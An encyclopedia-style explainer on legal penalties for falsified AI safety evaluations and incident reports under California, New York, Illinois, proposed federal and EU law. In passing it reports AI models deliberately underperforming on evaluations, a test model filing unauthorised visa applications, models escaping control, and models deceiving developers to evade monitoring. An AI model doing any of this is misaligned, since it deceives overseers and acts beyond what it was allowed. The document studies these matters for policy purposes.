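# Legal sanctions for falsified safety evaluations and incident reports at AI developers

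## Safety records at AI developers and the ways they can be falsified

Legal sanctions for falsified AI safety records are the fines, criminal charges and other measures a government can use to punish a frontier developer, or someone who works for one, for lying about how dangerous an AI model is or what went wrong with it. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models using more computation than a legal threshold, usually 10^26 operations. They test their own models and write most of the records that everyone else relies on.

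Some safety records report the results of evaluations, which measure a model's dangerous capabilities or behaviour, or how well its safeguards work. Others describe incidents, in which a model did harm or got around the limits its developer had set. Falsification means knowingly making a record false or mislading by inventing, altering or omitting information, whether or not the law required the company to write the record. Concealment means knowingly withholding, destroying or delaying a record that the law requires a company to keep or disclose.

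### One evaluation, from test run to audit

Suppose a frontier developer wants to know whether its new model can break into computer systems. The company has a safety framework, a set of published rules for testing models and for what it will do when a model crosses a risk threshold. In this example, the company may not sell a model that solves more than 50 of 100 hacking tasks until it adds safeguards.

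An engineer runs the 100 tasks, and a grading program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The crudest way to falsify these results is to enter results for tasks that never ran. A subtler way is to run the model without the software tools that a real attacker would give it, then report the genuine score as the result of a full-strength test.

An evaluation run leaves an internal log with the transcripts, settings, model version and scores. Someone could change 57 recorded successes to 47, or delete the transcripts so that nobody can score them again. Every later document draws on the log, so authors who don't know it was altered will repeat the false figures.

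The safety team then writes a decision memo telling the executives what it found and whether the release can go ahead. A falsified memo might omit the run that crossed the threshold or state that testing was complete when it was not. Commercial pressure is strongest at this stage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams inside developers to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a release date. An early sign-off is poor practice, and it becomes falsification when the signatory knows that the statement being signed is untrue.

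The public then gets a model report, which developers often call a system card. The main danger is selective reporting, because a report can mislead even if every number in it is true. Suppose the model solves 55 of 100 such tasks on average and the developer runs the test five times. If the tasks are independent and equally hard, a single run has about an 18% chance of scoring 50 or below, and the lowest of five runs has about a 64% chance. A developer that publishes only its lowest run therefore has a good chance of showing a pass for a model that fails on average, without altering any results. Readers would have trouble noticing because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, public information rarely reveals the precise test conditions or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

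Where a law requires a filing, the developer sends much the same account to a regulator. The filing can be falsified in the ways already described, but its recipient has legal powers, and a named person, who may never have opened the log, is usually responsible for it.

An outside audit, if there is one, comes last. It can include verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, and a fresh evaluation of the model. A developer can defeat verification by handing over an edited log, and can defeat a fresh evaluation by supplying a different version of the model. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible. They place the best current practice at the lowest level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells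 them. A clean audit today is therefore decent evidence against carelessness but much weaker evidence against a determined effort to deceive.

### One incident, from alert to report

Incidents leave messier records because nobody plans them. An automated monitor, an employee or an outsider detects something odd. Someone logs it, a team works out what happened and how bad it was, and the company decides whether it must tell anyone. The workshop slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, use "incident reporting" to mean formal notice to a designated government body, as distinct from the looser exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments.

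In autumn 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told the US State Department that one of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications through a public web form in August and one more in May, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The department processed none of them. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish news report, dates Anthropic's detection of the incidents to late September. The earliest application was therefore months old when the government heard of it, though Anthropic had apparently known for a few weeks at most. Neither account suggests that the company hid anything. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that President Trump set up on October 4, nevertheless warned that it would not tolerate delayed reports. Whether a report is late depends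 a great deal on whether the delay is measured from the event or from its discovery.

Falsification can begin at the first alert. An engineer who knows that a model reached an outside computer can close the alert as a test glitch, which keeps the event out of the log. Someone can delete the model's activity records before investigators ask for them. The team that grades severity can leave out some of the affected systems so that the event no longer appears to meet the legal definition of a critical safety incident, which a frontier AI law requires the developer to report. Those definitions can be narrow. According to Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections For Employees In The AI Sector*, California's covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury.

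The recorded date of discovery is especially tempting to change. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a bill that would give developers seven days from discovering dangerous activity to report it to the Commerce Department. A company that learned of a break-in on the 1st of the month could make a late report look punctual by writing "the 20th" in its log. The bill would also let a company file a first notice and complete it later, which is sensible because early accounts are often wrong. An incomplete first report is not falsified if it contains what the company knew that day.

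Finally, a developer may not report an incident at all. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI firms have often disclosed breakouts by their models weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Outsiders cannot tell from a company's silence whether it concealed an incident or failed to notice it.

### Error, disagreement and broken promises

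A safety record can be wrong without anyone having falsified it. Grading programs have bugs, and engineers test the wrong version of a model. A model may also cause an unusual kind of error by deliberately performing below its ability during a test, a risk that Brundage and colleagues expect to grow. The developer then publishes a score that understates the danger, even though no one at the company has lied. Some laws excuse such mistakes through a good-faith exception, which covers wrong statements made honestly and reasonably in the circumstances.

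Disagreement over method can be hard to distinguish from deceit. Competent testers can disagree about whether a model should get one attempt at each hacking task or ten, and whether a half-finished break-in counts, and so arrive at scores of 45 and 60 for the same model. A developer that discloses its method allows readers to dispute it and has falsified nothing, even if most experts would have chosen a different one. It does falsify the record if it tries both methods, keeps the one with the lower score and writes that it had chosen that method beforehand.

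Breaking a safety promise does not by itself falsify a record. In September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents in which, Reuters reported, it said it would err on the side of transparency. If OpenAI later withheld an ambiguous event, it would break that promise, but that alone would not mean the framework was false when published. A promise is a lie when made only if the company never meant to keep it, and that is hard to prove. Courts in investor lawsuits make a similar distinction. Mondaq's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* describes a federal court in California that dismissed claims over a software company's statements about its AI because the statements were either forward-looking or too vague to mislead anyone. "We will test every model before release" is forward-looking, whereas a log can contradict a statement of fact such as "We tested this model in June and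 it solved 47 tasks."

### Who relies on the records

Outsiders cannot easily repeat the tests. Developers keep many details confidential, sometimes for good reason, since a full account of how a safeguard failed would help attackers. Some models run only inside the company. Outside testers usually get access under individually negotiated contracts, and according to Brundage and colleagues, the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Governments face similar limits. An executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 asks companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release, but participation is voluntary, as Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) explains.

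Many people base decisions on a developer's safety records, so an error in those records affects all of those decisions. The developer's executives use the safety memo to decide whether to release a model. Officials decide whether the model needs closer scrutiny and, after an incident, whom to warn. Hospitals, banks and government agencies choose which model to build on, and insurers decide whether to cover the result. Some insurers exclude AI harms altogether because they cannot assess them.

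Brundage and colleagues argue for audits on economic grounds. Careful testing costs money, and if buyers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, a careless company can make the same safety claims while spending less. The argument supports punishing false claims equally well, since a penalty takes away some of what the careless company saved.

### The legal vocabulary

A developer that alters a safety evaluation score can face both a civil penalty and criminal prosecution. A civil penalty is a sum that a government recovers through a civil action, without a criminal conviction. In American courts, the government generally has to show only that its civil claim is more likely than not to be true. To convict someone of a crime, it must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and a person who is convicted may go to prison.

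Laws differ in the mental state they require, meaning what the accused knew or intended. An engineer who carelessly typed 47 instead of 57 in the log was negligent. One who typed 47 knowing that the true figure was 57 acted with knowledge. One who did so because an investigator had asked for the file also intended to obstruct. A law that requires only negligence applies to all three engineers, while one that requires intent to obstruct applies only to the third.

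Materiality requires that a false statement be capable of affecting the decision of the person or body it was made to. In the imaginary framework above, changing 51 to 50 is plainly material because it moves the model from restricted to unrestricted. Changing 83 to 82 is probably not material, although it is just as deliberate. Materiality is easier to judge when thresholds are published than when a report merely calls a model "safe".

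Laws also differ in whether they require a developer to disclose information or only prohibit it from lying. A developer that stays silent when a reporting law requires disclosure violates that law. Laws against fraud and deception mostly prohibit lying, so a company that says nothing usually doesn't violate them. But if a developer advertises strong safeguards and leaves out the test in which they failed, the omission can make its claims misleading.

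### Silence and falsehood in US federal law

In an explainer published on September 16, 2026, Reuters found no broad federal requirement for AI companies to disclose dangerous model behaviour, such as deceiving users or breaking into other systems, before it causes concrete harm. Federal and state laws do impose narrower duties. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator, can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its product, including by concealing known weaknesses. Some states, including California, have gone further with laws aimed at AI developers.

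A developer may have no clear federal duty to tell the public about an alarming test result if there was no data breach, no effect on investors and no injured consumer. But if it publishes a report saying the test found nothing alarming, it risks liability for deception. A lawyer concerned only with federal liability would therefore advise the company to publish less.

The finding still held at the start of December 2026, although in October the Super Intelligence Force had declared that reporting incidents and repairing the damage was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News observed that the available account specified no sanction and no way to monitor compliance. A White House declaration does not by itself create a penalty. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that on October 17 the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, was still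 treating mandatory reporting as an option under consideration. The task force's recommendations are due around the beginning of February 2027.

Congress had not filled the gap either. The FRONTIER Act would require developers of the largest models to report safety incidents and submit to outside verification (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On December 1, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that one of the bill's two authors was still rewriting it.

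A federal duty to report safety test results might not need a new statute. In January 2024 the Biden administration began using the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require some developers to give their results to the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). Prairie Public's claim that any regulation would have to come from Congress therefore looks a little too strong. The Decoder lists mandatory safety evaluations for some models among the measures that Trump rolled back after returning to office.

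As of early December 2026, no court appears to have convicted a frontier developer, or held one liable, over a falsified safety record. Federal prosecutors in New York have indicted two executives since 2024 over allegedly false statements about AI, but according to Mondaq, those charges concern their companies' capabilities and revenues, and the alleged victims are investors. The closest thing to a test case is a pending suit that California's attorney general filed against OpenAI on November 16. It alleges, among other things, that the company misled consumers about its efforts to test its models safely. According to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, OpenAI replied that it had acted thoroughly and transparently to understand and correct the models' behaviour, and that the suit singled it out for a problem all the major laboratories face.

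## US frontier AI laws that forbid false safety statements

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law aimed at frontier developers, and a bill in Congress would create a federal version. Unlike ordinary laws against fraud and deception, the state laws require developers to disclose safety information and report certain incidents. California and New York also penalise false statements. California's law has applied since January 1, 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027.

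### What California requires and forbids

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 operations. That total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, according to the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

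When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a report with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. These internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so outside researchers have little chance of spotting a false one.

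No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it is following its safety framework. The ban applies to any kind of document, including system cards, letters to state officials and blog posts.

The ban covers a wide range of documents, but its subject matter, catastrophic risk, is much narrower. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control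 of its developer or user. A lie about how often a chatbot encourages self-harm would fall outside the ban, however many people relied on it.

The definition could also complicate a case about hacking. In the earlier example, the developer's model solved 57 of 100 hacking tasks, but the developer reported 47. If the tasks measured how well the model attacks computers by itself, the score clearly bears on a listed risk. If they measured how well it helps a human hacker, the developer could argue that the score has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, because the clause on expert help doesn't mention cyberattacks. A large developer would still have a problem, because its framework set a limit of 50 and the false score also misrepresents whether it followed that framework.

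SB 53 has a good-faith exception for false statements that were both honest and reasonable, but it doesn't require the state to show that the developer knew its statement was false. If a bug in the grading program changed a score from 57 to 47, and a check that everyone in the field performs would have caught it, the company was honest but arguably not reasonable, so it could still be liable. The ban therefore covers some negligence as well as falsification. The act doesn't specify who has to prove good faith, and that could decide a close case, since most of the evidence would be inside the company.

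SB 53 also requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The developer may amend its first report when it learns more.

A large frontier developer can owe a civil penalty for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident or failing to follow its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it, so a hospital that bought a model because of a false safety report cannot, though the act does not affect the hospital's other legal remedies.

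Unusually, a large developer that breaks one of its published safety rules violates California law and can face a penalty even if it meant to follow the rule when it published it.

### Where California's law has gaps

The clearest gap is that SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, although the law also forbids smaller ones to make false statements about catastrophic risk and requires them to report incidents. A start-up with almost no revenue could raise billions of dollars from investors, train a model above the threshold and publish a false account of the model's dangers without owing a civil penalty under SB 53 itself. A fast-growing company also gets some delay, because the law classifies developers by their revenue in the previous calendar year.

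The gap may be smaller in practice. SB 53 states that its duties add to those under other laws, and California's unfair-competition law lets the attorney general sue over business practices that violate another statute. This route is workable, but the penalties would be those of the unfair-competition law, and a start-up's lawyer would contest its use this way.

The incident definition leaves out more. It has four categories:

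- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

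Under SB 53, only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights but had not yet used them to hurt anyone, the developer would have nothing to report. Anthropic's test model, which submitted visa applications to the State Department, also injured nobody, so the episode would be reportable only if the model had deceived Anthropic to get around its controls and had shown a materially higher catastrophic risk in doing so. A developer can therefore often keep an embarrassing escape quiet without falsifying anything.

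The law is less clear about false incident reports than about missing ones. Suppose a developer loses control of a model, one person dies, and the company files on time but lies about what the model did. The death makes the incident reportable, but the ban on false statements covers statements about catastrophic risk, and one death is far below the threshold of 50. The attorney general could argue that the lie concerned the company's management of catastrophic risk, or that a false report isn't the report the law requires. Both arguments seem reasonable to me in ordinary English, but the drafters could have settled the question by explicitly banning false statements in incident reports.

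Some of these gaps were deliberate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing shortly before the final votes, lists changes made to address opponents' concerns. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception, and limited some incident categories to events that actually cause harm. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and dropped independent audits, which would have been required from 2030. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it.

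The good-faith exception has a decent justification, since a company that fears a penalty for every mistake will publish as little as it can. The narrower incident definition is harder to defend because it can leave out near misses, which regulators could learn from before anyone dies.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally passed the legislature with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and lawmakers agreed to cut those maximums to $1 million and $3 million and bring the act much closer to California's SB 53. Her office said at the signing that the attorney general could sue large developers that failed to file required reports or made false statements. It also said that developers would have 72 hours to report a safety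 incident after determining that one had occurred, compared with 15 days in California.

A higher maximum penalty for repeat violations is sensible because it gives a company that has already been penalized a reason to change. But it does little to deter a first lie, which may be the most serious one.

New York also set up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, and large frontier developers must register with the office. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a company must list its names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and renew the filing every two years or whenever something material changes. If it submits false information, the office can hold a hearing and, without going to court, charge it $1,000 for each day it fails to correct the error.

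Registration details matter far less than test results, but this penalty for a false record is well designed. It grows until the company corrects the record, so the company always has a reason to do so promptly.

Illinois's law, SB 315, has the strictest checks on developers. Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of whether developers comply with their frontier AI safeguards, starting in 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both helped negotiate the law. Annual audits could do more for honesty than a higher penalty would, because developers can be penalized only for false statements that someone discovers. The audits will help only if auditors can see the original logs, not just summaries prepared by the company.

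### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first prominent public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required extra safeguards against such a model behaving deceptively or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI released it without them. If so, OpenAI did not follow its own framework, which is a violation that SB 53 penalises.

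OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the extra safeguards were meant for models that combined high cyber capability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. The Midas Project replied that the wording was clear and that the tests were too indirect to show that the model lacked it.

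The allegation concerned a broken rule, but it could also support a false-statement claim. If the framework did require the safeguards, any statement by OpenAI that it had followed the framework was false. OpenAI would then rely on the good-faith exception. Its argument would be fairly good because it set out its reading of the framework in the model's system card, where readers could see it and disagree. That looks much more like a dispute over interpretation than an attempt to hide a test result.

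The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no court appears to have ruled on the allegation. The allegation still exposes a weakness in laws that enforce a company's own rules, because after a dispute like this one, a cautious lawyer would recommend vaguer rules. The Assembly committee noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. Instead of writing "we will apply safeguard X to every model that scores above 50," which the attorney general could enforce, a developer could write "we will apply appropriate safeguards to higher-risk models," which commits it to almost nothing.

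### The federal FRONTIER Act bill

The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill, would put much of this system into federal law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, and its cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but sorts companies differently. A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

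The bill would close the clearest gap in California's law. Its spending test would cover some heavily funded start-ups that California treats as small, and its main penalty would apply to any frontier developer that breaks the reporting rules, whatever its size.

Its incident rules are stricter too. A developer would have to report theft of model weights or loss of control of a model even if nobody was hurt. It would have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. That trigger is harder to manipulate than "discovering" an incident, the trigger in California's law, because a company couldn't delay the deadline by putting off its formal conclusion. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

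The ban on false statements, in section 4(e), is oddly narrow by comparison. It applies only to the transparency report that a developer publishes when it releases a model or substantially modifies one. In that report, the developer may not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" or knowingly convey a false impression about any required subject. The ban doesn't cover incident reports, safety frameworks or the regular summaries of risk from internal use, although a general federal criminal law against lying to the government could apply if a developer lied in an incident report to the Commerce Department.

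The word "knowingly" makes the bill more lenient than California's SB 53, because an honest but careless error would not violate it. It also makes the bill's good-faith exception nearly redundant, since few people can knowingly state something inaccurate in good faith. But the bill is stricter in that Section 4(e) has no materiality requirement. A developer that knowingly changed a score from 83 to 82 would violate that section, but would probably be excused under SB 53.

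The bill adds a separate rule for very large developers. They would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess how they manage catastrophic risk, then report to the Commerce Department on the findings. A material misrepresentation or omission in that report would bring a penalty of up to $1 million. This rule reverses the earlier test, requiring materiality but not knowledge. I can't see a good reason for applying different standards to two documents that may describe the same safety failure, and a final version ought to use the same standard for both.

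Most violations of the reporting rules would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day a violation continued would count as a new one. The US attorney general and any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports could sue. They could also ask a court to order compliance, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties.

The bill's only criminal penalty is for willfully violating an order under Section 8, not for lying. That section would let the Secretary of Commerce order a model suspended or restricted if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A willful violator could face up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Violations would also carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day.

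The bill gives developers an incentive to conceal alarming results, because it punishes open defiance of an emergency order much more severely than concealment. The Secretary needs information to issue an order, and much of it would come from the developer. A company that disclosed an alarming result and then defied the resulting order would face prison sentences and penalties of $10 million a day, while one that left the result out of its transparency report might never receive an order and would risk only $1 million a day under the bill. Other criminal laws narrow this difference.

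### A false report left standing for 90 days

Suppose a large frontier developer with no earlier violations knowingly publishes the false hacking score of 47 in a model report and corrects it after 90 days. Suppose also that New York's law is already in effect, that the score counts as a statement about catastrophic risk, and that a court treats the publication as a single false statement.

In California the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. SB 53 has no daily penalty, so the cap would be the same whether the company corrected the report after a day or a year, although a court could choose a lower figure for a quick correction. The attorney general might seek a higher total by counting several violations. A report that gave a false score and also falsely claimed compliance with the framework could contain two, for a maximum of $2 million. The act doesn't define a violation, so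 it's unclear how a court would count them.

In New York the maximum is also $1 million, or $3 million if the company has violated the act before. Under the federal bill it would be 90 times $1 million, or $90 million. The table compares these figures with the penalties for leaving false registration details uncorrected over the same period.

| Law | False model report, 90 days | False registration details, 90 days |
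|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | No registration requirement |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million ($3 million for a repeat violation) | $90,000 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act bill | $90 million | $900,000 |

The $90 million figure assumes that a violation continues for as long as the false report stays online. The bill counts each day that a violation "continues", but a company could argue that it makes a statement only once, on the day it publishes the report, which would make the maximum $1 million, as in California. The government would point to the bill's words about conveying a false impression, since a report that stays online misleads new readers every day. I think the government has the better argument, but Congress could remove the doubt by requiring developers to correct a report once they know it is false. New York's registration rule already works that way.

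A duty to correct would also cover a company that makes an honest mistake and later discovers it. If the company learned of the error on day 31 and left the report online through day 90, a penalty for those last 60 days would seem fair. Section 4(e) as written leaves unclear whether the company would owe anything, because it did not know the statement was false when it made the statement.

The federal false-statement ban would not apply to a falsehood in an incident report, so the government would have to argue that a false report amounts to no report at all. If it won, the penalty could start running when the 72-hour deadline passed and reach about $87 million over the same 90 days. If it lost, the penalty under the bill would be zero. The penalty shouldn't vary this much with a judge's interpretation of the word "report".

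### Which government's rules would apply

Section 9 of the bill would preempt state law by stopping states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Those areas cover most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws in all three states would be "federalized", although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive.

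The exchange would have exposed developers to potentially much larger penalties for false statements and ended the exemption for smaller developers. But it would probably have replaced California's ban, which covers false statements about catastrophic risk in any setting, with one that covered a single type of document. States could still have enforced laws that don't single out AI developers, including laws against deceiving consumers.

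Trahan has since changed course. On November 19 she released an outline that would make the federal law a minimum and let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues add that the new version would expand incident reporting and that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by December 1. She had not released the full text by late November, so it isn't yet clear whether she has extended the false-statement ban to incident reports.

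Under a federal minimum, someone would have to decide which law protects people more, a question that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises but doesn't answer. The comparison could be hard for false statements, because California's law covers more statements and doesn't require that the developer knew they were false, while the federal bill has higher penalties and covers smaller companies. A court might have to compare the laws clause by clause, and a developer could spend years disputing which one it had violated.

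The original bill is unlikely to become law in its present form. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers under a Republican president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan interest in frontier safety rules but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

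The Trump administration has also tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement, under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, responded that the commission had no authority to preempt state law. Colorado replaced its act before any court ruled on the suits against it.

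An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers still have to follow SB 53. The act does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If a defence contract required a company to keep a test result secret, the company could argue that SB 53 no longer required it to publish that result, but the secrecy requirement would not obviously permit it to publish a false one.

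### The White House demand for disclosure

By contrast, the federal Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure in October, which is faster than California's 15 days or the federal bill's 72 hours. The demand reportedly carried no penalty, but a developer that ignored it might lose government contracts or goodwill.

A developer that answers the demand by giving federal officials an account of an incident can be prosecuted if it knowingly lies about something material.

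California could use SB 53 to penalize developers that violate federal incident-reporting standards. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead of California's, but failing to meet it violates SB 53. If the task force published suitable written guidance, a developer that broke it could therefore face a penalty of up to $1 million in California, even if the guidance carried no federal penalty. This would apply only to large developers that chose the federal standard, and they would have little reason to choose one much stricter than California's.

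### The First Amendment objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish or compel speech. Frontier AI laws punish false statements and compel developers to publish safety information, so a developer could challenge both provisions.

A developer's best precedent for a compelled-speech challenge is probably *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The federal appeals court that covers California held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. A frontier developer could argue that catastrophic AI risk is just as controversial. Some researchers doubt that such risks exist, and a company that shares their doubts would still have to publish a plan for managing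 them.

California's reply would start from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court gave the government more freedom to require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. The number of hacking tasks a model solved is a fact about a product, even if people disagree about how much it matters. The state could add that SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and methods. I find this reply convincing for test results and incident reports, but less convincing for safety frameworks, in which a company has to explain what it considers dangerous and what it intends to do about it.

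The ban on false statements also raises a free speech problem. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals. Six of the nine justices voted against the law and rejected the idea that the government can punish a statement simply because it is false. But the main opinion also recognised that governments may punish fraud and lies told to officials. *Alvarez* therefore offers little protection to a developer that knowingly files a false report with a regulator or falsifies a safety score to win customers.

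California's ban goes further than those cases. Suppose the head of a frontier developer writes a newspaper article arguing that fears about AI are overblown and that the company's models pose no catastrophic risk. He believes this, but a court later finds the belief unreasonable given the company's own test results. SB 53 could penalise the company even though the article was a sincere contribution to public debate. The state might argue that the article was advertising, since misleading commercial speech has no constitutional protection. The company would argue that it was political opinion, which courts protect very strongly.

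The federal bill avoids most of this difficulty because it covers only official reports and requires knowledge that a statement was false. That makes it easier to defend in court, but it would not penalize a developer for false statements in an interview. A better compromise would cover every required filing, including incident reports, as well as statements to customers and officials, and would require knowledge only for statements in general public debate.

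Under SB 53, if a court finds one provision or application of the act invalid, the rest remains in force. A court could therefore bar a penalty for a claim in a newspaper article and still allow one for the same claim in a system card.

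## Penalties for false information under European, British and Chinese law

The European Union can impose much larger fines for a false safety record than California or New York can. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including American ones. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the usual American threshold, so a frontier developer that sells its largest models in Europe should expect to face the act's strictest rules for models. Britain has no comparable statute, and China's main reporting rules concern computer networks, not AI models.

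### From a request to a fine in the EU

Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the companies that sign it: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, and ten for a death. The code requires companies to report a theft even if nobody gets hurt, but California does not.

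Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can also request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance, without waiting for an incident. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for a false answer. A person with legal authority to represent the company must supply the answer. Lawyers may reply for their client, but the company remains fully responsible for what they send and can be fined for an altered log even if the lawyer who sent it acted honestly.

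If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. If the developer in the earlier example gave the Commission its false hacking score of 47, a new test score near the true 57 would cast doubt on that answer but would not show who changed the number.

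The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover (revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a developer that "intentionally or negligently" supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, including a heavily funded start-up with no revenue, which California's penalty clause would exempt.

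Negligence is enough for a fine, so the Commission does not have to prove that anyone lied. A company that sent a mistyped score without checking it could be fined. Article 101 has no separate good-faith exception, but a company that took proper care and still made a mistake would not have been negligent. The article also does not require the error to be material, though the fine has to be proportionate and would presumably be small or zero for a trivial error.

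EU merger law, which uses the same words about intent and negligence, gives some idea of how this works. In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for telling officials during its purchase of WhatsApp that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services. The Commission found that Facebook staff had known otherwise and that the company had been at least negligent. It also said the false answer had not affected its decision to approve the purchase. A developer that misreports a score could therefore be fined even if the true score would have changed nothing.

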